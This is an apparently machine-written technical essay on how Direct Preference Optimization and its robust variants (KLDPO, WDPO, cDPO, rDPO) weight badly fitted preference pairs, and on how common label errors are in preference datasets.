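# Hard or Mislabeled? How Robust Variants of Direct Preference Optimization Weight the Pairs They Fit Worst

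## How DPO weights a pair, and why it may fit one badly

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to the judgments, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO replaces both steps with training directly on the judgments, using a loss about as simple as a classifier's.

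DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. The labels come from hired annotators or from another language model. Some labels are wrong, some are nearly random, and every training run ends with pairs that the model fits badly. Researchers have proposed many "robust" variants of DPO to deal with such pairs. Some variants give badly fitted pairs more weight, and others give them less. Plain DPO already weights pairs unequally.

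### From the Bradley-Terry model to a weight

DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%, so under this model, judges will sometimes disagree. The model can't represent two groups of judges with different rewards, because it uses the same r for everyone.

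RLHF looks for the language model π that earns the most reward, minus a penalty (with strength β) for drifting away from a reference model π₀, usually the same model before preference training. The solution has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues solve this for the reward and get

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the *margin*:

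m = β log [π(winner|x) / π₀(winner|x)] − β log [π(loser|x) / π₀(loser|x)]

The margin m measures how strongly the model in training favors the labeled winner, relative to the reference model. The model assigns probability p = σ(m) to the recorded label being right, and the DPO loss on the pair is −log p. Minimizing this loss over a dataset is maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley-Terry model.

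The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which makes the gradient

−(1 − p) · β · [∇ log π(winner|x) − ∇ log π(loser|x)]

The bracket sets the direction of the training step, which makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The factor 1 − p, the *gradient weight*, sets how strongly the pair affects that step. It is near 0 when the model already strongly favors the labeled winner, and near 1 when it strongly favors the labeled loser. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing this factor can cause the language model to degenerate.

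At the start of training, π equals π₀, so every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. A margin therefore becomes negative only during training, when the other pairs move the model away from that pair's label. The weight can never exceed 1, even though the loss has no upper limit.

Four pairs will serve as an example from here on.

| Pair | Margin m | p | Loss −log p | Weight 1 − p | Share of total weight |
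|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 5% |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 22% |
| C | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 32% |
| D | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 41% |

Pair D has eight times the weight of pair A, and C and D together take almost three quarters of the total. (These are shares of the weight. The actual push also depends on the size of the bracketed term, which differs from pair to pair.)

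### Four ways to become pair D

The label may be *flipped* because an annotator misread the responses, or didn't check them, and marked the worse one as the winner. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found pairs in which raters had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Each training step on such a pair teaches the model the opposite of what people want.

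The comparison may be *ambiguous*, meaning that competent judges would split nearly evenly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to curate preference data at scale, repeatedly found pairs on which even trained annotators could not confidently choose. The right p for such a pair is about 0.5. Some push on D is then fine until the margin reaches 0, but training on a single recorded label keeps pushing past that point.

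Or the pair may be *hard*, meaning the label is correct but the model has not learned to rank the responses. For example, a math question may have a correct short answer and a long answer with an error, in a dataset where longer answers usually win. A developer would want this pair to get a large weight. But annotators are also more likely to mislabel hard pairs. The Skywork team notes that human annotators may lack the expertise for some math and coding problems. *RLTHF* (2025), which describes a method for sending selected pairs to human annotators, reports that when a reward model scores the data, labeling errors become "intertwined" with the hard-to-annotate samples.

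Finally, the label may record a *minority preference*, where the annotator meant the choice but most other people would have chosen differently. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to research that traces annotator disagreement to ambiguity, subjective interpretation and plural values as well as to noise. Whether D should keep its weight depends on who will use the model. If the users resemble the minority more than the training pool did, a developer would regret having reduced D's weight.

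The literature often merges these cases. For instance, *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses "noisy" for both incorrect and ambiguous pairs, then models the noise as true preferences that flip at random with a fixed probability ε.

### Why the loss cannot separate them

The DPO loss depends only on m, so every pair at m = −3 has a loss of 3.05, whether or not its label is correct.

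More training data does not remove the problem. Suppose that, on a large set of similar prompts, 75% of people prefer a cautious answer and 25% a blunt one, and each pair gets one label. Training settles at a probability of 0.75 for the cautious answer. At that point each majority label has weight 0.25 and each minority label has weight 0.75, but there are three times as many majority labels, so their opposing pushes balance. Now suppose instead that everyone prefers the cautious answer and annotators flip a quarter of the labels. The labels have the same 75/25 split, training settles at the same probability, and the worst-fit quarter of pairs has the same loss of 1.39, even though those labels are now mistakes rather than a minority's honest opinion.

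*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a robust variant of DPO, gives the general formula. If a share P of judges prefers a response and labels flip at rate η, the best-fitting DPO model gives that response a probability of P + (1 − 2P)η of being preferred. When 90% of judges agree and 25% of labels are flipped, the probability is 0.70, the same as for a 70–30 split with no flipped labels.

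This holds at the optimum, but real training stops short of it. Liang and colleagues also work out how close to the optimum a model must be before DPO's loss is guaranteed to be lower on a correctly labeled pair than on a flipped one. The tolerated gap in probability is (1 − 2η)/2 · (P₁ + P₂ − 1), where η is the share of labels flipped and P₁ and P₂ are the shares of judges who back the true winner in each pair. With 30% of labels flipped and 60% support in both pairs, the model must be within 4 percentage points of its optimum for the guarantee to hold, which is hard to achieve midway through training.

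Song and colleagues observed this in a DPO run on HH-RLHF with the model Qwen3.5-9B. They compared pairs that an AI arbitrator had confirmed as faulty with several other groups, including a clean control group. At step 100, the average losses of all groups were within 0.03 of each other. By step 200, the average loss of the faulty pairs had separated from that of the pairs the arbitrator had cleared, and by step 1,200 it was 0.955, against 0.543 for clean pairs. Later in training, then, the loss helps distinguish faulty pairs from clean ones on average, but it is weak evidence about any single pair, because the trained model agreed with the label on 41% of the faulty pairs and disagreed with it on 29% of the clean ones.

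### How many labels are wrong?

The answer matters, because a badly fitted pair is more suspect in a dataset full of errors. Liang and colleagues put preference noise at 20–40% and cite seven papers for it. One of the seven is Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, who give the same range and list where their numbers come from. They define noise as disagreement with the ground truth. The papers they draw on measured other things:

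- The 19–37% for human labels comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where pairs of human labelers agreed on 81% of votes with ties excluded and 63% with ties counted. This is disagreement between two people, with no check on who was right. Gao and colleagues describe the labelers as crowd workers, but the original study calls them expert-level, and most were graduate students.
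- Figures of 22% for summaries and about 28–31% for dialogue come from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They are the rates at which a language model's labels differed from human ones.
- The 26.3% and 34.8% for two other datasets are what remains after subtracting a reward model's accuracy from 100%, with accuracies taken from *UltraFeedback* (2023).
- Rates of roughly 35–37% and 41–42% come from *Llama 2* (2023) by the same subtraction, the first for Meta's own reward models and the second for GPT-4.

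Subtracting a reward model's accuracy from 100% is a poor way to estimate label errors, because a weak model disagrees with many correct labels. The 26.3% for SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences, comes from one reward model. Other models in the same *UltraFeedback* table score 54.6% and 80.0% on SHP, which would put the estimate at about 45% or 20%.

*Llama 2* suggests that much of the remainder consists of near-ties. Meta's annotators recorded how much better the winner was in each pair. Meta's safety reward model picked the same winner as the annotators in 94.3% of the safety pairs they had marked "significantly better" and in 55.3% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. The average, 64.5%, is the source of one of the noise figures above, and most of that noise seems to come from near-ties.

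The 19% disagreement rate between human labelers overstates how often each one errs. If two labelers err independently at the same rate, and every disagreement is an error by one of them, each is wrong about 11% of the time.

More recent work has examined the labels themselves, most often those in HH-RLHF. Song and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each audited pair with a similar pair that seemed to contradict it. The model flagged 14.9% of randomly chosen training pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen test pairs as faulty. *RLTHF* reports that a reward model trained on all the human labels contradicted 25% of them. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, which flagged 39%.

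These numbers measure different things. Pan and colleagues' count covers 321,600 items, twice the number of pairs in the training set, which suggests that they scored each response on its own. A decent response that lost to a better one can then look mislabeled, so 39% is probably far too high as an error rate. The 25% contains a good number of real mistakes, since the *RLTHF* team flipped those labels, ran DPO on both versions, and concluded that flipping had corrected more labels than it spoiled. Song and colleagues checked their AI arbitrator, Gemini, by giving the flagged test pairs to two more models. Any two of the three agreed on only 60–68% of verdicts. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors, but at least two arbitrators confirmed only 118, and all three confirmed 38.

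The share of pairs flagged also varies widely between datasets. The same tool that flagged 39% of HH-RLHF flagged 48% of SHP and between 1% and 6% of three others. Pan and colleagues argue that noise depends on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. This conflicts with the assumption that every pair has the same flip rate.

Disagreement between people is much more common than confirmed error. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) re-analyzed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, counting ties as a separate answer. Even on the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowdworkers gave different answers on 23.6% and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

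Some of that 9.2% may reflect a real difference in taste between experts and crowd, but random slips could produce it too. If every annotator independently picked the wrong winner one time in five, unanimous groups of two would name opposite winners on about 11% of items. One person's view isn't always stable either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared each annotator's scores on similar prompts in PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of such prompt pairs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read the responses, considers it difficult to tell whether disagreement stems from differing opinions, low confidence or careless work. It suggests looking at reading behavior, such as abnormally fast reading, but a preference pair doesn't contain that information.

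A reasonable guess is that 10–20% of the labels in a dataset like HH-RLHF are plainly wrong, and that a larger share are near-ties or matters of honest disagreement. Suppose 15% are faulty, and that the model contradicts 59% of faulty labels and 29% of clean ones, as the trained model did in Song and colleagues' run. Then about a quarter of the labels it contradicts would be faulty. This estimate is rough, since the faulty pairs in that run came from a pool already flagged as suspicious, and the faulty share is probably higher at a margin as low as D's. Still, a low p alone doesn't show that a label is wrong.

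Liang and colleagues call DPO's weighting "aggressive" and consider it risky when labels are wrong, though they grant that it may be useful on clean data. Distributionally robust optimization trains against the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance. Given the same four margins, methods based on it give D even more than its 41%, to prepare the model for users whose preferences differ from the annotators'. Methods designed to withstand labeling errors instead correct for an assumed flip rate or cut the weight of pairs like D directly.

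## The case for giving badly fitted pairs more weight

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) argue for worst-case weighting because a model's users may not share the preferences of the annotators who labeled its training data. In their view, preferences vary with region, demographics and social trends, and training on a fixed dataset pulls the model toward what the majority in that dataset liked. A model that does well on average can then fail badly when its users no longer resemble its annotators.

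A small group can have a high loss without raising the average much. If a tenth of the pairs come from a group whose mean loss is 3, that group adds only 0.3 to the average. Often the developer can't check each group's loss, because the dataset doesn't record who belongs to which group. High losses may be the only sign of such a group, and giving high-loss pairs more weight protects its members without anyone having to identify them.

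In the earlier example of a 75–25 split between a cautious and a blunt answer, DPO settles at 0.75, where its average loss is 0.56. If the shares reverse after release, the loss nearly doubles, to 1.11. A model that had settled at 0.63 would have a loss of 0.59 on the original mix and 0.87 on the reversed one. For a developer who can't predict who the users will be, adding 0.03 to the loss on the original mix looks worthwhile, because it lowers the loss by 0.24 if the shares reverse.

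### The worst distribution nearby

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a general way to buy such insurance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss under one distribution. DRO minimizes it under the worst distribution P in a set:

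min over models of [ max over P in the set of the average loss under P ]

The set usually contains every distribution within a distance ρ of the training data. A larger ρ covers bigger shifts but makes the model fit the training data less well. At ρ = 0 the set contains only the training data, and the method is plain DPO.

Xu and colleagues measure distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and call the result KLDPO. Plain DPO gives each of the n training pairs probability 1/n. A nearby distribution gives pair i probability wᵢ, and its divergence from the data is Σ wᵢ log(n·wᵢ). The KL set can therefore only reweight pairs already in the dataset, and no choice of ρ can add a preference that no annotator recorded.

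To find the worst distribution, choose the wᵢ that maximize Σ wᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on pair i, while keeping the divergence within ρ and the total at 1. Attach a multiplier τ to the first constraint and μ to the second, and set the derivative to zero:

ℓᵢ − τ(log(n·wᵢ) + 1) − μ = 0, so wᵢ ∝ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)

Xu and colleagues call τ the robustness temperature. A larger ρ means a lower τ, and a lower τ means steeper weights.

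These weights multiply the weight 1 − p that DPO already applies. Since ℓ = −log p, the factor exp(ℓ/τ) equals 1/p^(1/τ). With wᵢ held fixed while taking the gradient, the full gradient weight is therefore (1 − p)/p^(1/τ). At τ = 1 this is (1 − p)/p, which equals exp(−m). For the four example pairs the weights are 0.14, 1, 2.7 and 20. Pair D's share of the total weight rises from 41% under plain DPO to 84%, C gets 11%, and A and B divide the remaining 5%. Unlike plain DPO's weight, exp(−m) has no upper limit.

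By the same formula, when a share s of otherwise similar pairs carries the minority label, KLDPO with a fixed τ settles at odds of ((1 − s)/s)^(τ/(1+τ)) for the majority's answer. With s = 25% and τ = 1, the odds are √3 to 1, which gives the probability of 0.63 above. At τ = 0.1, the probability is 0.52. So where people disagree about the same prompt, worst-case weighting moves the model toward indifference but never makes it prefer the minority's answer. It can do more for a minority whose prompts are recognizable, for example because they are in a dialect, since the model can then learn to answer that group differently without making its answers worse for everyone else.

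If the 25% are labeling errors, everyone actually prefers the cautious answer. Training still ends at 0.63, but the extra weight on badly fitted pairs protects against nothing, and the loss measured on correct labels is 0.46, against 0.29 for plain DPO.

### Other neighborhoods

The choice of which distributions to include in the set matters as much as the decision to prepare for the worst one. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) prepares for shifts in prompts and measures distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. If such a set contains only reweightings of the training pairs, a radius of 0.1 lets D's probability rise from 25% to at most 35%, however high its loss is. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu et al., 2025) minimizes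 the worst-case loss over the regions of the data most relevant to human preferences.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects to guarding against shifts in prompts and responses. Developers control how they collect both, and more data reduces the uncertainty about them but is unlikely to settle what people prefer. The paper's method, DPO-PRO, therefore guards only against errors and shifts in the preferences. The objection is a fair one against KLDPO, because the worst distribution it considers can contain more difficult prompts without any change in people's preferences. *TPO* (2026) distinguishes shifts in groups, prompts and preferences, and argues that no earlier method covers all three in one objective.

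Xu and colleagues also propose WDPO, which uses the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into another. The nearby distributions therefore include slightly altered pairs as well as reweighted ones. Finding the worst of these distributions is impractical for a language model, so WDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss, proportional to how much the loss changes when the input changes slightly. Text can't change by small amounts, so the code takes the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. WDPO thus addresses preference shift by penalizing sensitivity to the data, without reweighting the pairs. Xu and colleagues did not run it on their largest model because it needs a second gradient computation at each step.

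### AdaBoost had the same weights

AdaBoost, a classification algorithm from the 1990s, combines many simple rules into a weighted vote. After each round, it weights each example in proportion to exp(−m), where m is the margin by which the vote favors the recorded label. KLDPO matches AdaBoost exactly at τ = 1. With τ fixed, training for the worst distribution means minimizing the average of exp(ℓ/τ), which at τ = 1 equals AdaBoost's exponential loss plus a constant.

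*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) describes AdaBoost's sensitivity to randomly flipped labels as well documented. It explains that the flipped examples lead the algorithm away from a classifier that would still have been good. Long and Servedio proved a general version in 2010, which *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates. For any rate of random flips below one half and any loss from a broad convex family, there is a learning problem on which minimizing that loss over weighted votes does no better than guessing.

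*What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) quotes many papers that treat this theorem as evidence against convex losses. The theorem also covers the logistic loss, which plain DPO uses, so it is a weaker argument against KLDPO than it seems. In practice, the losses differ in degree. Researchers believe that LogitBoost, a relative of AdaBoost that uses the logistic loss, is less sensitive to flipped labels, though it also fails when there are many of them. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) adds that the results don't settle whether the loss, the algorithm or their combination causes the failure.

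A language model is also far more flexible than a vote of fixed rules, which can help or hurt. On a large set of similar prompts with 25% of labels flipped, KLDPO at τ = 1 loses confidence but still ranks the right answer first. But when a flipped pair is the only one of its kind, no correct labels offset it, and a flexible model under growing pressure to fit it can learn the wrong answer.

### What happens at the temperatures in use

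Xu and colleagues used τ between 0.5 and 1 in their runs with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In the reported leaderboard runs with Llama models they went down to between 0.005 and 0.1. Those runs also had a β of 0.01, against 0.1 for GPT-2, so the same change in the model's probabilities produced a margin only a tenth as large. Pair D's share of the total weight depends on both settings:

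| Setting | D's share, example margins | D's share, margins a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 41% | 28% |
| τ = 1 | 84% | 32% |
| τ = 0.5 | 97% | 35% |
| τ = 0.1 | over 99.99% | 65% |
| τ = 0.05 | over 99.99% | 88% |
| τ = 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| τ = 0.005 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The right-hand column applies to the Llama runs, though at the two lowest temperatures the choice of column makes no difference. When margins are small, the loss falls by about half of any rise in the margin. At β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, a pair whose log probability ratio is one unit lower than another's therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight, and a pair ten units lower gets about 22,000 times the weight. Responses in these runs could be 1,024 tokens long. On a 500-token response, ten units is a difference of 0.02 per token, which ordinary training will easily produce. In the 8B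 run, the gradient at a single step probably came almost entirely from a handful of the 128 pairs in the batch, and perhaps from one.

The implementation departs from the theory in two ways. In theory, the developer picks the radius ρ, and the losses determine τ. Xu and colleagues instead pick τ directly, so the implied radius grows as the losses spread out. At the first step, every loss is 0.69, so all the weights are equal. The implementation also computes weights within each batch, so it optimizes for the worst mix of 128 pairs (64 for GPT-2) rather than of the whole dataset.

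The code gathers losses from all processors and subtracts their mean before exponentiating. This mean is proven only to bound the exact constant in the formula, but that matters less than it appears to in the appendix, because subtracting any constant scales all the weights by the same factor. The ratio of two pairs' weights still depends only on the difference in their losses, divided by τ.

For a simplified class of models, KLDPO's parameters provably approach the worst-case optimum as the dataset size n grows. The bound on their error shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. The bound's constant also contains the exponential of the ratio between the largest loss and a lower limit on the temperature. With a loss of 0.69 and a temperature of 0.005, that exponential is about 10^60, which makes the bound too large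 to be useful in practice. The guarantee also doesn't address wrong labels, because the worst case is defined around the distribution that produced the labels, including any errors.

### Tests under a preference shift

The emotion experiment comes closest to testing the argument. Xu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 classifier to score text for five emotions and used its fear and anger scores as rewards. A second GPT-2 wrote two completions for each prompt, and a mixture of 90% fear and 10% anger determined which was preferred. The evaluation then shifted the mixture step by step toward anger, using both weighted arithmetic and weighted geometric averages of the two scores. DPO did best near the training mixture and lost a good deal of reward as the evaluation moved away from it. KLDPO and WDPO stayed roughly level across the range and earned more reward than DPO under the larger shifts.

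These results match the theory's prediction that the model does slightly worse on data like its training data and better on other data. Any method that fits the training preferences less closely would probably show the same pattern. All runs used the same β. A DPO run with a higher β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, would have shown how much of the gain comes from the weights.

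For the second test, the team took rewards from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on preferences from an equal mix of two objectives, in three combinations, and evaluated it on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures in every combination. In one combination, the training objectives were correctness and helpfulness, so the shift between training and evaluation was smallest on those two measures. Under DRO, we would expect some loss of performance there, but the robust methods won on both. Winning on every measure suggests that the robust methods simply trained better under these settings, or that DPO trained badly.

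The third test has the largest gaps. For each prompt in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, the team sampled ten responses and paired the one ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They trained three sizes of Llama on these pairs and ran the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six standard benchmarks. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 |
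|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MATH | Hard competition problems | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The 3B model scored 0.55 on IFEval with DPO, 0.62 with WDPO and 0.74 with KLDPO. The gains were smaller on the 1B model, which scored 0.48 with DPO, 0.49 to 0.52 with WDPO and 0.53 to 0.56 with KLDPO.

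These benchmarks have right answers, so they test a change of task more than a change in what users want. Before any of this training, the instruction-tuned model scored 80.4% on IFEval, according to the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*. Evaluation setups differ, and a user's post on Hugging Face, *Inquiry on Performance Metrics Decrease in LLaMA 3.1 Strict Levels*, reports 73% if a prompt counts only when the model follows all of its instructions, and 81% otherwise. On either figure, KLDPO left the model about where it began or slightly below, and DPO made it much worse. DPO's 3% on MATH also looks like damage, perhaps to the format of the answers, since Meta reports 52% on a broader and easier version of that benchmark.

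Not every score favored KLDPO. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, says GPQA questions have four answer choices, so guessing would earn 25%, and all three GPQA scores are close to that. On MuSR, KLDPO lost 8 to 10 points. One of MuSR's three parts asks the model to pick the best of three ways to assign people to tasks, and KLDPO scored 0.24 and 0.28 on it, below the 0.33 expected from guessing.

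The low β could plausibly explain the damage. At β = 0.01, a pair's log probability ratio must favor the winner by 200 units before DPO's weight on it falls to 0.12. DPO therefore keeps training on pairs it already ranks correctly, and the model drifts far from where it started. In the 8B run, DPO's IFEval score dropped from 0.62 after two epochs (passes through the data) to 0.53 after four. KLDPO at a low temperature gives almost no weight to pairs that the model already ranks well, which would limit the drift. If this explains its advantage, a higher β might give plain DPO much of the same benefit. Xu and colleagues kept β at 0.01 in all the Llama runs, so their comparison doesn't test this.

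### Were any of the labels flipped?

Xu and colleagues did not deliberately flip labels in any of these tests. In both Llama experiments, the preferred response was the one with the higher ArmoRM score. The leaderboard pairs set the best of ten responses against the worst, which made the winner as clear as the method allows. By ArmoRM's standard, every badly fitted pair in those runs was hard rather than mislabeled. A single scoring rule produced all the labels in a run, so the data also contained no minority of annotators.

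The emotion test is less clear because the paper describes its labels in two ways. According to the appendix, the mixed reward determined the winner, which suggests that the higher-scoring completion always won. According to the main text, the team assigned labels using the Bradley-Terry model. If they sampled from it, the labels were extremely noisy: emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, so two completions can differ by at most 1, and the one with the lower reward would have won at least 27% of the time. KLDPO would have held up despite this noise, but only at temperatures of 0.5 and above. The experiments offer no evidence about labeling errors at the temperatures used for the leaderboard results, where one flipped pair could dominate a whole batch.

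## The case for correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who worries more about wrong labels than about new users could try to remove the mislabeled pairs, but a high loss is weak evidence that any single pair is mislabeled. If labels flip at random at a known rate, the developer can correct for the flips without finding them. Suppose a random 20% of the people filling in a yes-or-no survey tick the wrong box, and 68% of the forms are marked yes. If P is the true share of yes answers, then 0.8P + 0.2(1 − P) = 0.68, so P is 80%.

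Ray Chowdhury and colleagues apply this reasoning to DPO, assuming a flip rate ε that is below one half and the same for every pair.

### Two losses from one assumption

Under this model, a recorded label can arise in two ways. Either the labeled winner is truly preferred and the label survived, or the loser is preferred and the label flipped. The probability of the recorded label is therefore (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and minimizing −log of that would be exact maximum likelihood. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed a simpler loss in a 2023 note and called it conservative DPO (cDPO):

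cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

This loss averages two logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of an average, so by Jensen's inequality it is never below the exact loss. It is also a form of label smoothing, an older technique that trains a classifier toward a less certain target. At ε = 0.2, the target probability for the labeled winner is 80% instead of 100%.

Averaged over the random flips, the cDPO loss does not equal the DPO loss on the true labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that does. Let m be the margin in favor of the true winner, and let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss on the correct label, so that L(−m) is the loss on the flipped one. The new loss R has to satisfy

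(1 − ε)R(m) + εR(−m) = L(m)

and the same equation with m and −m exchanged. These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and their solution is the robust DPO (rDPO) loss:

R(m) = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

We can check this by substituting R into the left side of the first equation. In the numerator, the coefficients of L(−m) are −ε(1 − ε) and +ε(1 − ε), which cancel. The coefficients of L(m) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator. Only L(m) remains, so the loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels for any model parameters.

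Natarajan, the third author of the rDPO paper, had published the same correction for ordinary two-class problems in 2013. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extended it to many classes under the name backward correction and noted that the corrected loss can be negative.

### Neither loss singles out pair D

The two losses look more different from DPO than they are. Since L(−m) − L(m) = log[p/(1 − p)] = m, we can replace L(−m) with L(m) + m in both formulas:

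cDPO loss = L(m) + εm

rDPO loss = L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

Each is the DPO loss plus a straight line in the margin. A line has a constant slope, so each method adds the same constant to the gradient weight of every pair. The weight is (1 − p) − ε for cDPO and (1 − p) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove this as a lemma by differentiating the original formulas. With ε = 0.2, the four example pairs get these weights:

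| Pair | p | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Share under DPO | Share under rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 5% | 12% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 22% | 23% |
| C | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 32% | 29% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 41% | 35% |

rDPO raises every weight by a third of a point. This flattens the ratios between pairs, but D still has the largest weight, and its share only falls from 41% to 35%. Most of the lost share goes to A, the pair the model already fits best. A higher flip rate flattens the weights further. At ε = 0.4 they run from 2.1 to 3.0, and D's share is 29%. That is close to DPO with its weighting factor removed, the variant that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a language model degenerate.

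cDPO lowers every weight by 0.2. Subtracting a constant makes ratios steeper, so D, which had 1.30 times the weight of C under plain DPO, now has 1.42 times its weight. The large change is at the other end. A's weight is negative, meaning that training makes the model less sure of a label it already agrees with. The sign changes at p = 1 − ε, so cDPO pulls every pair toward a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2.

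Descriptions of cDPO and rDPO often give the wrong impression of how they treat individual pairs. cDPO lowers the weight of flipped and correct labels by exactly the same amount, and the pairs most likely to be flipped keep the most weight. *PORT* (2026), a paper on reweighting individual tokens, nevertheless describes cDPO as a term that "down-weights the influence of potentially flipped labels". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains rDPO as subtracting out the contribution of flipped labels. This is true on average over many pairs, but on any one flipped pair, rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does.

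### Opposite corrections for the same problem

cDPO and rDPO use the same ε and move away from DPO in opposite directions. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, found the same opposition in ordinary classification. They let the smoothing rate go below zero, so that the target for the recorded label exceeds 100% and the target for the other label is negative. For two classes, the negative rate that exactly cancels random flips gives the coefficients in the rDPO loss.

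The three methods settle at different probabilities. In the earlier example, where everyone prefers the cautious answer and annotators flip 25% of the labels, plain DPO settles at a 0.75 probability that the cautious answer is preferred. If a share Q of the recorded labels favors an answer, cDPO settles at Q + (1 − 2Q)ε, a formula that Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) derive for smoothed losses in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*. In the example, with ε = 0.25, that is 0.625. The flips had already reduced the share of labels favoring the cautious answer from 100% to 75%, and smoothing applies the same shrinkage again. rDPO reverses the effect of the flips and moves toward a probability of 1.

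cDPO's 0.625 is almost exactly where KLDPO settled on the same labels at τ = 1. A method meant to resist labeling errors and one meant to prepare for a preference shift can thus produce the same model, because both make it less sure of the majority answer.

Smoothing can still be the better choice, because neural networks tend to become overconfident even on clean data and smoothing counteracts that. Wei and colleagues show that if a cDPO smoothing rate of a would be best on clean labels, the best rate with flip rate ε is (a − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When a is 0.1, some smoothing helps as long as fewer than 10% of labels are flipped, and beyond that the best rate is negative. Their experiments on small standard datasets also found that positive rates did best when noise was low and negative rates did best when it was high. It was much better to start with the plain loss and switch to negative smoothing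 later, since networks learn the clean and easy examples first.

### Right on average

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO moves faster than DPO or cDPO in the wrong direction when a pair is flipped. They reply that fewer than half the pairs are flipped, so it also moves faster in the right direction on average. For example, across many pairs at a margin of 0 with 20% of labels flipped, the average push toward the true winner is the weight times (0.8 − 0.2). This is 0.30 for DPO, 0.18 for cDPO and 0.50 for rDPO. DPO would also give 0.50 on clean labels.

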